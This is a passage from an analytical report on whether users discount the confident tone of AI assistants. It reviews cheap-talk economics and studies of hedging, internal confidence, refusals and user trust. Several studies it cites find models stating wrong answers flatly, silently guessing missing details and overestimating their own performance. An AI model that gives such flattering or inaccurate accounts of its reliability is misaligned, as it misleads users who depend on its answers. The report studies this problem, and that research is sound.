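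The comparison with Sally is also strained because Sally knows her own ability. An assistant may have no usable information about whether "1978" is right, and then even candid wording couldn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024), in *Bayesian Bullshit*, model a speaker of this kind, who neither knows nor cares about the truth, and find that a listener who is unsure whether the speaker is informed can sometimes be better off for that uncertainty. But the user's calculation needs only the frequencies, so its result is the same whether the assistant conceals its doubts or has none.

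### Inflated language and credulous listeners

In these models the listener is never fooled on average, because she knows the speaker's strategy. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, asked what happens when some listeners simply believe what they hear. Their examples include advertisers, academic referees and share analysts.

Suppose a house will be worth £300,000 next year, and an estate agent who knows this wants buyers to expect £310,000 on average. Informed buyers know how she exaggerates and work back to £300,000 whatever she says, so she can raise the average only through the credulous ones. If half of all buyers are credulous, she has to forecast £320,000. The credulous half then expect £320,000, the rest expect £300,000, and the average is £310,000. If only one buyer in ten is credulous, she has to forecast £400,000 for the same average.

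In general, the exaggeration equals the speaker's bias (£10,000 here) divided by the share of buyers who are credulous. So when fewer buyers are credulous, the exaggeration grows, and those who remain credulous end up further from the truth. The informed majority lose nothing, but they don't protect anyone else. Half-informed buyers do no better than credulous ones in this model. If the credulous tenth all learn to discount forecasts, but by too little, the agent raises the forecast until the discounted figure is £400,000 again.

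The basic pattern also applies to assistants, in that some readers correctly discount an assistant's wording while others take the same wording at face value. The formula applies less well, because it describes a speaker who adjusts her claims to her audience. It also requires claims that can always be raised, as a house price can, whereas expressed confidence can't go beyond certainty.

Informed readers can decode the agent because each true price has its own inflated forecast, so £400,000 always means £300,000. Kartik and colleagues note that this works only up to a point when claims have a maximum. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik studied speakers who are penalised for misrepresentation and found that, however large the penalty, some of them still bunch together on the highest messages. The academic referees who call every candidate outstanding do the same, so readers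 can no longer use their letters to tell good candidates from superb ones. Users likewise can't tell a 95% answer from a 45% answer when an assistant states both in the same flat way.

People sometimes discount exaggerated language without being told to. *Communication in context*, by Casella, Kartik and colleagues, describes an experiment in which one player could make a non-binding offer to share $10 with another, who then decided whether to play. When two players competed to be chosen, average offers in the first laboratory round rose from $4.80 to $5.60, but the sums that players expected and received hardly changed. Recipients of a $6 offer under competition most often expected $5. Online participants took the offers more literally, and 44% of those who saw a $6 offer under competition expected exactly $6. They may have been more trusting, or just in a hurry, since the online version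 took about three and a half minutes. Even the laboratory players had an easier job than a chatbot's user, because they had to correct for a dollar's exaggeration in offers that still varied.

### What employers lost with the cover letter

Employers on Freelancer.com, a website for hiring people for short jobs, gave less weight to how well cover letters were tailored once tailoring had lost its value as a signal. In April 2023 the site gave some of its workers a tool that wrote a cover letter tailored to the job with one click. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between how well a letter was tailored and whether the worker got a callback then fell by 52%. The fall was larger among employers who had recently hired for similar work. Because employers couldn't see who had used the tool, the fall also affected workers who had written their letters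 without it.

Readers can adjust, and experience seems to help, but employers used to be able to learn something from the letters themselves. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on the same site. Before language models spread, an application that was one standard deviation more tailored than another improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and more able workers found it easier, so it was a fair guide to ability. When Galdin and Silbert simulated the same market without this signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

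Cui and colleagues found no change in the total number of interviews, hires or completed jobs after the tool arrived. This is consistent with the simulation, where the overall hiring rate also barely changes and the main change is in who gets hired. The simulated employers come out about even because competition lowers wages by 5%, which makes up for the weaker workers. Nothing similar makes up for an assistant's bad answers when a user can't tell them from the good ones.

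Another difference is that employers lost a signal they once had, while users of an assistant that has always sounded sure never had one.

### Other ways of judging an answer

When tailoring stopped being informative, employers on Freelancer.com gave more weight to workers' records on the site, although Galdin and Silbert estimate that such visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. A chatbot's user could also look for cues other than tone, but the philosopher P.D. Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* (2025) that five ways people usually decide whether to believe what they read all work badly for chatbots.

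A user can ask whether the source is an authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't be one, because it has a model of how people talk but no independent model of what they talk about. That claim about how the systems work is contested. But even a user who rejects it learns little by asking, because a reputation applies to the source as a whole and at best gives her the 70% she already had.

Magnus doubts even that figure, arguing that a single truth rate makes no sense for chatbots because accuracy varies with the product, the version, the topic and the phrasing of the question. This goes a bit far, since anyone can measure how often a given version answers a given set of questions correctly. But a user has trouble knowing whether her own questions resemble that set.

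People also judge by style. Someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, so fluent prose is some evidence of knowledge. Magnus argues that this doesn't hold for chatbots, because they write like experts whether or not the content is right. A user who has learned to ignore unhedged wording may still be swayed by correct jargon, and would have to discount that separately.

She can also ask whether the answer is plausible, though Magnus finds this useful only for rejecting answers. ChatGPT once told him that the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Anyone can reject that without knowing what the thesis is, because two of the names don't match. Plausibility is much weaker evidence that an answer is right, since a suspension bridge could easily have opened in 1978 whether or not it did.

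A more careful user might test the assistant on things she already knows and, if it does well, trust it on the rest. (Magnus calls this calibration, but this report uses the word differently.) The test is reasonable for an ordinary source, whose knowledge is unlikely to run out exactly where hers does. But Magnus found that ChatGPT could answer well on a much-discussed argument in the philosophy of science and then get a closely related but rarely mentioned thesis flatly wrong. In the example of the assistant with common and obscure questions, the things a user already knows are mostly common facts, so she will find it right about 95% of the time. If she expects the same accuracy on the obscure questions, she will overestimate it by 50 points, twice the error she would make by assuming 70%.

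Magnus took his examples from ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, and newer assistants would get many of them right. That raises the starting figure, but a user who tests an assistant on familiar questions will still overestimate its accuracy on unfamiliar ones if those are harder for it.

The last method is to compare several sources. Magnus thinks that asking a second chatbot, or the same one twice, adds little, and that a user who is going to consult traditional sources anyway might as well skip the chatbot. He has a point about dates, since looking up the Humber Bridge takes the same effort whether or not a chatbot has already answered "1978". The case for skipping the chatbot is weaker when an answer is easier to check than to find. A user who can't remember a film's title can describe the plot to a chatbot, then check the title it suggests in a few seconds.

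## Do assistants sound equally sure when right and wrong, and do users know it?

Step 3 of the cancellation argument is that users know assistants sound sure regardless of accuracy. This can be true only if assistants do sound this way. Several research groups have measured whether they do.

Studies of chatbot confidence are easy to mix up because they measure different things. Some examine the wording of answers, while others ask a model to rate its confidence as a number. Still others estimate confidence without asking, for instance by repeating a question many times and checking how often the answer changes. According to the review *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025), these differences in method help explain why some studies find that language models recognise the limits of their knowledge and others find that they don't. The cancellation argument is about wording, because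 that is what most users see.

### How often wrong answers carry a hedge

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) compared how confidently language models worded their answers with how accurate those answers were. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super. They asked for accurate and concise answers and did not mention confidence. Two raters then sorted the answers by wording, counting phrases such as "I think" and "might" as hedges.

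The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7% of answers) than when they were right (11.1%), so they didn't sound equally sure in both cases. But most of their wrong answers (75.3%) had no hedge.

Each question also appeared in a version with a key detail missing. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became a question about the tribe of "this chief". The table gives the hedging rates for both versions. The last two columns are calculated from those rates and the models' error rates.

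| Version of the question | Right answers that were hedged | Wrong answers that were hedged | Unhedged answers that were right | Hedged answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 8.2% | 22.3% | 65% | 36% |
| Key detail missing | 16.4% | 27.3% | 51% | 36% |
| Both together | 11.1% | 24.7% | 60% | 36% |

The complete questions are most like someone asking when the Humber Bridge opened. The models answered 61% of them correctly. Unhedged answers were right 65% of the time, only four points above that overall rate, while hedged answers were 25 points below it. These models therefore behaved much like the invented assistant that sometimes hedges. A user who ignored their wording would have judged the reliability of unhedged answers about right but trusted hedged answers far too much.

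A user who read the same answers as if a neighbour had given them would have done much worse. Using hypothetical hedging rates for the neighbour, he would have given each unhedged answer an 82% chance of being right, which is 17 points too high.

Sadi and colleagues measure how well wording tracks accuracy using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less sure than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means wording separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. The five models together scored 0.56.

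Gemma 4 31B hedged 39% of its wrong answers, but Nemotron 3 Super hedged only 17.5%. A user who had learned from Nemotron that hedges are rare would therefore overestimate how much she knew about Gemma.

The missing details also tested whether the models would disclose their guesses. About a third of the responses were refusals or requests for clarification. In the rest, the models picked a chief and answered, and 52% of those answers were wrong. Only 27 of 471 answers included a note that something was missing or identified the person the model had assumed. A user who had forgotten to name the chief would usually have had no sign that the model had chosen one.

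The raters didn't count "likely" or "generally" as hedges, so some answers labelled "unhedged" did express some uncertainty. At first the raters agreed only moderately about which answers were hedged, though they agreed completely after rereading the definitions and scoring the wording again. Their initial disagreement suggests that ordinary readers might also differ over what counts as a hedge. Some questions came from a collection designed to trip models up, and 14 referred to multiple-choice options that the models couldn't see, so the error rates are probably higher than for everyday questions. The instruction to be concise may also have discouraged hedging. The study included none of the proprietary models behind ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude.

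### Wording and the model's own confidence

A model may sound sure of a wrong answer because it has no doubt to express. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested this by comparing the wording of models' answers with the models' internal confidence. They measured confidence by having each model answer the same question 20 more times and counting how many of the new answers agreed with the original. If a model first answered 1978, and 12 of the 20 new answers gave the same date, its confidence in that date would be 60%. Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated how decisive the wording was on a scale from 0 to 1. Its ratings correlated moderately with people's (about 0.67).

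In a test of 16 models on ten sets of questions, the models often expressed no uncertainty without instructions to do so. Their average decisiveness was close to the maximum even when their answers kept changing.

The overall score is based on the gap between decisiveness and confidence, and gives equal weight to answers at every level of confidence. A model whose wording always matched its confidence would score 1, and a model that sounded completely sure of everything would score about 0.5. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 0.41, GPT-4o-Mini averaged 0.45, and no model averaged above 0.54.

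Instructions to express uncertainty helped somewhat. Gemini's average rose to 0.61 and GPT-4o-Mini's to 0.52 with the best simple instruction for each set of questions. Liu and colleagues then wrote more elaborate instructions that told models to reflect on their confidence before answering, which improved the scores by up to 61%. Instructions can therefore change the flat tone, but a user who simply types a question gets it by default.

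Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested some newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They considered a possibility that earlier work had missed. A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but consistently, so an attentive user could learn what it meant.

The models had instructions to hedge when uncertain, so the study didn't test their default wording. Liu and Cohan calculated each model's average internal confidence in the sentences containing each hedging phrase and in the sentences without a hedge. The averages were close together, typically varying by 16% of their mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

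Most models ranked the phrases in a fairly similar order across tasks, but this was partly because sentences without a hedge kept their place. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences. A user could therefore learn something from whether this model hedged, but much less from whether it wrote "probably" or "possibly".

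Wording can also vary for reasons unrelated to how sure a model is. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that 59% of the confidence phrases GPT-4o used in Japanese were weak, while 80% of those it used in Mandarin were strong. The prompts included examples, so these aren't rates for ordinary conversation. But they roughly match the habits of speakers of those languages, and a Japanese user could easily mistake a polite convention for doubt. The argument allows assistants' tone to vary, provided the variation is independent of whether they are right, as it is when only the language changes.

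A model's internal confidence is a better, though imperfect, guide to accuracy than its wording. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reports that measures based on internal confidence usually have an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. The 0.56 for wording comes from other models and other questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that assistants could warn users about many more of their errors than they do.

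Even wording that perfectly matched a model's internal confidence couldn't warn users about every error. A model that gives the same wrong date 20 times out of 20 will seem confident on any measure based on how consistent its answers are. If its wording reflected that confidence, it would state the date flatly, and a user who knew how well the wording matched the model's confidence would have more reason to believe the date.

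### Asking an assistant how sure it is

A user who doubts an answer such as "1978" can ask the assistant how confident it is. The figure it gives is separate from the confidence its tone implied, and only users who ask will see it. But it does show whether the assistant can give users more useful information than its tone conveyed.

Trent Cash and his colleagues asked people and chatbots to predict how well they would do at several tasks, then to estimate their performance afterwards. The tasks included answering trivia questions, predicting American football results and playing a drawing game like Pictionary. Carnegie Mellon University reports that both people and chatbots tended to be overconfident beforehand, but only the people lowered their estimates after doing badly. In the drawing game, Gemini predicted that it would identify about ten of 20 sketches. It identified an average of 0.93,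 then estimated that it had identified 14.40.

ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5 sketches on average, about as many as the human participants, and Sonnet was less overconfident than the other chatbots. The researchers collected data over two years, using successive versions of the chatbots, so the overconfidence wasn't limited to a single release.

The Gemini result is little evidence about tone. Gemini estimated its total for a whole round of sketches because the researchers asked it to, and it could have given the same estimate whether it had called each sketch "a boat" or "possibly a boat". The result is better evidence that asking for a confidence figure can mislead users further, since a user who relied on Gemini's estimate would have expected it to be right about 72% of the time.

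Daniel Oppenheimer, who worked on the study, says that if he had asked for the population of London, the assistant would have searched the web, answered correctly and reported a suitable level of confidence. The researchers chose questions about future events and drawings partly because a search wouldn't settle them. Many everyday questions are more like the one about London, and an unhedged answer to them does no harm if the search goes well.

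An earlier poster on the same research, Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie's *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (2024), shows that chatbots aren't always overconfident, even about future events. ChatGPT's confidence in its football predictions closely matched its overall accuracy, while Bard (an earlier name for Gemini) was slightly overconfident and the human participants were slightly underconfident. But none of them was much more confident about the predictions that came true than about the others, so their confidence in a particular prediction was a poor guide to whether it would come true.

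Yona and colleagues call the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones discrimination. ChatGPT showed little of it here, much like the user who rated every answer 70% likely to be right.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 open models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. On questions with a fixed set of possible answers, the ratings had an average correlation of only 0.135 with the probability the model had internally assigned to its choice. The average gap between the ratings and accuracy was 19 percentage points for models in their raw state and 29 points for models trained to follow instructions, as chat assistants are. Adding criticism or praise to the prompt raised the ratings without making them more informative.

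Cash's advice to ask a chatbot how sure it is has limited value, because an answer stated without hedging already sounds confident, and a high confidence figure adds little to that impression.

### Assistants that decline

Assistants can also show doubt by declining to answer, and some do so far more often than others. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini gave no specific answer 52% of the time, and the older o4-mini declined 1% of the time.

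When an assistant declines questions it would mostly get wrong, its remaining answers are more reliable. In an invented example, an assistant would get 60 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. It declines 35, of which it would have got 30 wrong, and gets 55 of the other 65 right, or about 85%. A user who knows this can trust an unhedged answer from this assistant more than one from an assistant that answers everything.

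The argument's defender can accept that and limit step 3 to the answers an assistant chooses to give. Among those 65 answers, the ten wrong ones may sound exactly like the 55 right ones. The user should then start from an 85% chance that an answer is right and ignore the tone, as the argument recommends. But that estimate is right only for this assistant, and she has to know how often it declines to answer.

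A model that declines questions to avoid errors also withholds correct answers, which helps explain why many models rarely decline. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that gets 25% of answers wrong and whose internal confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones about as well as is typical. To cut its error rate to 5% by declining, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. On SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of the test, most of the leading models they plotted seldom declined a question and made many errors as a result.

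Newer models don't always decline to answer more often. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It penalises wrong answers, so guessing doesn't help a model's score as it does on most tests. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, GPT-5.5 gave more correct answers on this test than its rivals, but it also gave more wrong answers and declined less often. By autumn 2026, the Artificial Analysis results page, *All evaluations*, included Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5. The most accurate model listed there was Claude Fable 5.1, which answered 68% of the questions correctly and either declined the rest or got them wrong.

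The test doesn't show what the models do by default, though. One of its prompts, reproduced in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), instructs the model to be clear if it doesn't know, and adds that this is better than a wrong answer. Few people include such an instruction when they ask about a bridge, so a model that declines readily in the test may still guess when answering them.

The claim about assistants in step 3 is therefore roughly right about the wording of the answers they give, but wrong if it means that they never show doubt. How often they do depends on the assistant, the question and the instructions, so a user can't learn a single rate and apply it everywhere.

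### What users would have to believe

These measurements don't show what users believe. The claim that everyone knows chatbots are overconfident could mean that users believe chatbots make mistakes, that they also believe chatbots sound just as sure when they are wrong, or that a user looking at "1978" will think this date may be one of the mistakes. The cancellation argument works only if users believe that chatbots sound just as sure when they are wrong, and apply that belief to the answer in front of them.

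Knowing that chatbots make mistakes doesn't protect users from a confident tone if they expect those mistakes to sound hesitant. Suppose a man thinks chatbots get a third of their answers wrong but sound unsure when they do. He would believe a flat "1978" more readily than a hedged one, so a confident wrong answer could mislead him. In a survey, he would still say that AI is often inaccurate, and might say that he doesn't much trust it. A survey about accuracy would therefore count him among the people who know better.

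Questions about trust have the same limitation. If someone says she trusts chatbots "somewhat", her answer is at best a rough guide to how often she expects them to be right, like the 70% the user in the earlier examples started with. It doesn't show whether a confident tone would raise that figure.

A survey could ask about tone directly: "When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, does it usually sound less sure than when it is right, about as sure, or more sure?" But people who had never considered the matter might pick "about as sure" because it sounds worldly. The best answer is also unclear. For the five models that Sadi and colleagues tested, "about as sure" is true of most wrong answers, but "less sure" is also defensible because the models hedged more when they were wrong.

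A better survey would ask how many of a chatbot's answers out of 100 are right, and how many out of 100 unhedged answers are right. For the complete questions in that study, the correct figures are 61 and 65. Someone who answered 60 and 85 would be treating the lack of a hedge as strong evidence that an answer is right, even if she also agreed that chatbots are overconfident. If she answered 60 and 60, her belief would be very close to the one the argument depends on. To test for common knowledge, the survey would also have to ask what respondents think other users would say.

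Press coverage gives people a chance to learn that assistants can sound confident when they are wrong. The headline of the Axios article on AI's "hyper-confident" language links errors with confident wording, so anyone who has read it has met the idea. But the article doesn't include a figure for how many people have absorbed it, and it remarks that using these tools still encourages people to assume polished answers are correct. Oppenheimer likewise thinks users may be less sceptical than they should be because AI answers confidently. These are informed opinions rather than counts of users, and they weigh against step 3.

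Even people who know that AI makes mistakes don't always suspect the particular output in front of them. Axios mentions a reporter who covered AI and lost his job for publishing quotations made up by an AI in a story about AI. It also reports that *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI is changing reality, contained several invented or misattributed quotations.

Such cases don't show that the chatbot's tone was responsible. The reporter may have been in a hurry, and an invented quotation looks the same as a real one however the chatbot introduces it. Axios also cites a March 2026 paper on service workers who failed to check AI-generated material. The paper found that the main reason was that nobody was paying attention to the errors. Someone in such a workplace might have passed on a hedged answer, such as "around 1978, I think", just as readily as a confident one.

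## Do users still read confidence from the way an answer is put?

Researchers have tested whether an assistant's wording affects users by rewording its answers without changing their content. If users gave the wording no weight, this would make no difference to how much they believed the answers. Researchers have also shown people a model's ordinary answers and asked how likely each one is to be right.

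Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 native English speakers living in the United States 40 questions each, with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. Some participants saw multiple-choice questions, from school to professional level, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM2. Others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini. All three models are several generations old, though people's reading habits probably change more slowly than models do.

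### Judging ordinary answers

In the first experiment, 122 participants read explanations in the models' usual wording. Steyvers and colleagues compared the participants' estimates with the models' own confidence on calibration and discrimination. They calculated the models' confidence from the probabilities the models assigned internally to their answers. To find the calibration error, they sorted each set of values into bands, measured the gap between the average value in each band and the share of answers in it that were right, and averaged the gaps. They measured discrimination with AUROC, on which 0.5 is no better than chance.

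People did worse than the models on both calibration and discrimination. Steyvers and colleagues call these shortfalls the calibration gap and the discrimination gap.

| Model | Calibration error of the model's confidence | Calibration error of people's estimates | Discrimination of the model's confidence | Discrimination of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.4 points | 26.4 points | 0.75 | 0.59 |
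| PaLM2 | 15.4 points | 29.1 points | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.1 points | 16.5 points | 0.78 | 0.59 |

On the multiple-choice questions, people's calibration errors came mainly from trusting the models too much, but that doesn't show that the tone was responsible. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the models' whole range of confidence, which made the set harder than usual. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. A participant who knew its usual accuracy and ignored its tone would have given every answer an 85% chance of being right, which is 22 points too high on average.

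The discrimination gap is harder to explain away, but participants probably couldn't have closed it by paying closer attention to tone, which was a poor guide to accuracy even in the newer models that Sadi and colleagues tested. Participants had little knowledge of their own to add. They also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. People who thought they knew a subject well judged the model's answers on it no better than people who didn't.

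### The same answer in different words

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models explain each answer in nine ways. The explanations began with words such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and ranged from a long paragraph to a single sentence. The researchers rotated these versions among 179 participants, so the wording had no connection with whether an answer was right. With all three models, participants still trusted "somewhat sure" answers less than "sure" ones, and "not sure" answers least.

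Assistants seldom say they are sure, though. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) included wording closer to what assistants normally use. The 304 participants, nearly all with some experience of language models, rated 12 factual claims and 12 opinions on a slider from 0 to 100. After each rating, they read an AI response and could move the slider. Some responses contained hedges such as "I'm not sure", some contained emphatic words such as "undoubtedly", and some contained neither. Wu and colleagues label the plain version "medium confidence", but it is the flat wording their model produced by default.

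Hedged responses moved people's beliefs towards the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points, emphatic ones by 13.2 and plain ones by 15.6. Plain responses were also more likely than hedged ones to make people change sides. These figures would have been about the same if readers had ignored the wording. The differences were larger when people started with weak beliefs, as someone asking an assistant for the date of an event usually does.

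The emphatic version claimed more certainty than the plain version but persuaded people no better. Readers may discount words like "undoubtedly", which would give the cancellation argument some support. Or they may already have thought the source of the plain version was sure, so the emphasis added nothing, which would help the argument less. Wu and colleagues asked participants how much the AI had influenced them, but not how sure it had seemed, so their results fit both explanations.

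In the factual half of the experiment the AI was always right, so its flat tone moved participants further towards the truth. Hedging a correct answer can do harm, and *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that low-confidence recommendations led users to reject accurate suggestions. These users were underreliant because they took the system's apparent confidence seriously.

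A defender of the cancellation argument can accept all these results. According to that argument, people ignore tone when they don't expect it to vary with confidence, and in both wording experiments they could see the tone vary from one answer to the next. They may have been reacting mostly to the hedges. Suppose a reader is 70% sure of every answer at first, but only 40% sure once she sees a hedge. If a third of the answers have hedges, as in Wu's experiment, she must be 85% sure of the others to keep her average at 70%. If only a tenth have hedges, she need only be about 73% sure of the others. People could therefore respond strongly to wording in an experiment full of hedges and still read very little into an unhedged "1978" from an assistant that almost never hedges.

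Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, partly avoided this difficulty by showing each person only one answer. Their 5,151 participants were American adults who used generative AI at least once a month. Each saw a screenshot of a chatbot's right or wrong answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Most versions also had a factuality indicator, a feature that helps the reader judge whether the answer is true. Some indicators showed high or low confidence as a label or a percentage, and one type used source icons with a phrase in the answer itself, such as "Plant experts agree" or "Not many sources list these same instructions".

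People who saw a high-confidence version rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for those who saw a low-confidence version. The effect didn't differ significantly whether confidence was expressed in phrases, labels or percentages. So people still respond to signs of confidence when they have no other answer to compare, but only slightly. This supports the view that the tone misleads people only a little. But whether the answer was right affected the ratings almost exactly as much as how sure the chatbot seemed.

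Participants also did not start out deeply suspicious. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 other chatbot users from the same polling panel, and about four in five said they had seen inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous month. The people in the experiment had probably had similar experiences, yet they rated the wrong answers 3.63 out of 5 on average.

### Wording that matches the model's confidence

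Because people respond to wording, an assistant could help them by hedging when it has reason to doubt an answer. Steyvers and colleagues used the ratings from their second experiment to estimate how much this would help. They kept only the ratings people had given to "not sure" explanations when the model's internal confidence was low, "somewhat sure" explanations when it was in between, and "sure" explanations when it was high.

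Both gaps narrowed. For GPT-3.5, the calibration error of people's estimates fell from 26.4 points with ordinary wording to 15.0, and discrimination rose from 0.59 to 0.69. Gains were smaller for PaLM2, and GPT-4o mini had the lowest calibration error of the three, at 11.1 points.

These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because Steyvers and colleagues chose the boundaries between low, middling and high confidence that gave the best results on the same ratings. When they averaged over all the boundaries they had tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 20.3 points and discrimination was 0.65, still better than with ordinary wording. But nobody in the study used an assistant whose hedges consistently matched its confidence. The participants whose ratings were kept had also read many hedges that didn't reflect the model's confidence, and people might come to trust consistent hedges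 more.

Judging the model more accurately didn't improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful without knowing the right one. Someone who reads "1978, but I'm not sure" about the Humber Bridge is in a better position because she can look up the date.

The estimated benefit depends on readers treating an answer's wording as a sign of confidence. If everyone had discounted the wording, as informed users do according to the cancellation argument, matching it to the model's confidence would have had no benefit.

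### When a system sometimes declines to answer

People might also read the same flat wording differently once they have seen how a system behaves. An assistant that sometimes says it can't answer could seem surer of the answers it does give. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 599 people in the United States, most of whom used AI tools at least several times a week.

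Each participant read 18 questions, such as what happens if you swallow chewing gum. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a true answer and a false answer to each question, both two short sentences long. The models were told not to include any warning that the false answers might be wrong. One group saw a system that answered every question. Four other groups saw a system that declined either two or four questions, sometimes with a brief reason, such as that it had found conflicting information. Participants rated the accuracy of the definite answers from 1 to 5. They also used a slider to rate how confident they thought the AI was in each response, including the refusals.

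The refusals didn't make the other answers seem more accurate. True answers had an average accuracy rating of 3.98 for the system that always answered and between 3.86 and 3.92 for the systems that sometimes declined. For false answers, the averages were 3.06 and between 3.05 and 3.16, respectively. Participants also didn't think that a system that sometimes declined was significantly more confident in its definite answers. They did notice that a refusal expressed doubt, since they rated the AI as about 46 points less confident when it declined than when it answered.

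Participants were right not to give the definite answers extra credit when the system declined other questions, because exactly half the definite answers were false in every group. A real assistant that declines the questions it would mostly get wrong becomes more reliable on the rest, but Nahar and colleagues rotated the refusals among the questions without regard to what the system knew. The result therefore doesn't show that people fail to adjust their reading of tone to a system's habits when they have reason to, so it doesn't undermine the cancellation argument, which depends on that sort of adjustment.

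The refusals also came at random points, so participants read some definite answers before they could have known that the system sometimes declined. On average, these made up a third of its definite answers when it declined two questions and a fifth when it declined four. Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that the random order kept them from testing whether a refusal affects how people read the answers that follow it. Their figures are also compatible with a modest effect. Participants rated the AI as 3.6 points more confident in its false answers when it sometimes declined, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to seven points.

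Nahar and colleagues varied how often the system declined to answer, while the cancellation argument is about what users know of its tone. The system gave every definite answer without hedging, and no group learned that it would sound the same whether it was right or wrong. The experiment is good evidence that people don't automatically take a few refusals as a sign that the remaining answers are reliable, but weak evidence about what they would do if they understood the tone. Experiments that warn users or give them feedback can test that more directly.

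Some of the results favour the repaired argument, which is only about whether users believe the answer. In the groups that saw refusals, participants rated the AI's confidence at roughly 80% for true answers and 70% for false ones, yet they rated the accuracy of the false answers at about the middle of the scale. They could think the AI was fairly sure of an answer without being convinced by it. However, confidence was rated on a slider and accuracy on a five-point scale, so the ratings aren't directly comparable, and a middling rating is still too high for a false answer. Many participants may also have already known that swallowing gum is harmless, which would have protected them whatever the tone.

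### Speed, length and reputation

The true and false answers in that experiment were stated equally flatly, so hedging can't explain the ten-point difference in perceived confidence. Participants may have first judged whether an answer seemed correct, then assumed that the AI was surer of the ones that did.

In the seven experiments of *Illusions of Confidence in Artificial Systems*, Colombatto and Fleming studied how people judge the confidence of humans and AI systems from their behaviour. People took slower responses as a sign of lower confidence, but they credited AI systems with more confidence than humans even when the two behaved identically. This difference appeared in visual perception and general knowledge tasks, and was weaker in the more subjective task of categorising emotions.

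Colombatto and Fleming traced the difference to people's prior beliefs about what humans and AI systems can do. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* summarises their *Communications Psychology* article, *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*. A user who believes an assistant knows dates will therefore tend to assume that it is sure of a date it gives, even if she ignores its phrasing.

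The same finding could also support the cancellation argument. If people infer confidence from presumed ability, news about chatbots' mistakes might make assistants seem less sure by making them seem less able, even if readers learned nothing about tone. But the effect would depend on how inaccurate readers thought the assistant was, and many people who know that chatbots make mistakes still consider them very capable.

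Length is another cue. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people trusted answers with long explanations more than answers with short ones, and trusted a bare sentence least. GPT-3.5's long explanations were typically 115 words and its short ones 34. The extra words didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Across the three models, their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare sentences, a difference that could easily be chance. A person who can talk about a bridge at length usually knows something about it, but a language model can write a paragraph supporting almost any date for the bridge.

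Detail had a similar effect in Wu's experiment, where responses with more facts, statistics and named sources were more likely to make people change sides. Readers' response to detail is easier to defend, because a named source gives them something to check and, on the factual claims, the details supported true answers. Still, a user who has learned to ignore an assistant's confident wording could easily be impressed by a statistic or reference she never looked up.

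Even an explicit confidence figure can suggest more than it should. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users about designs for such indicators. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it showed how much of the answer was accurate or how much came from the cited source. One woman assumed that the AI had already double-checked a very confident answer, so she wouldn't need to. If people can interpret "85% confident" in so many ways, they probably also differ in how they interpret an answer that gives no figure.

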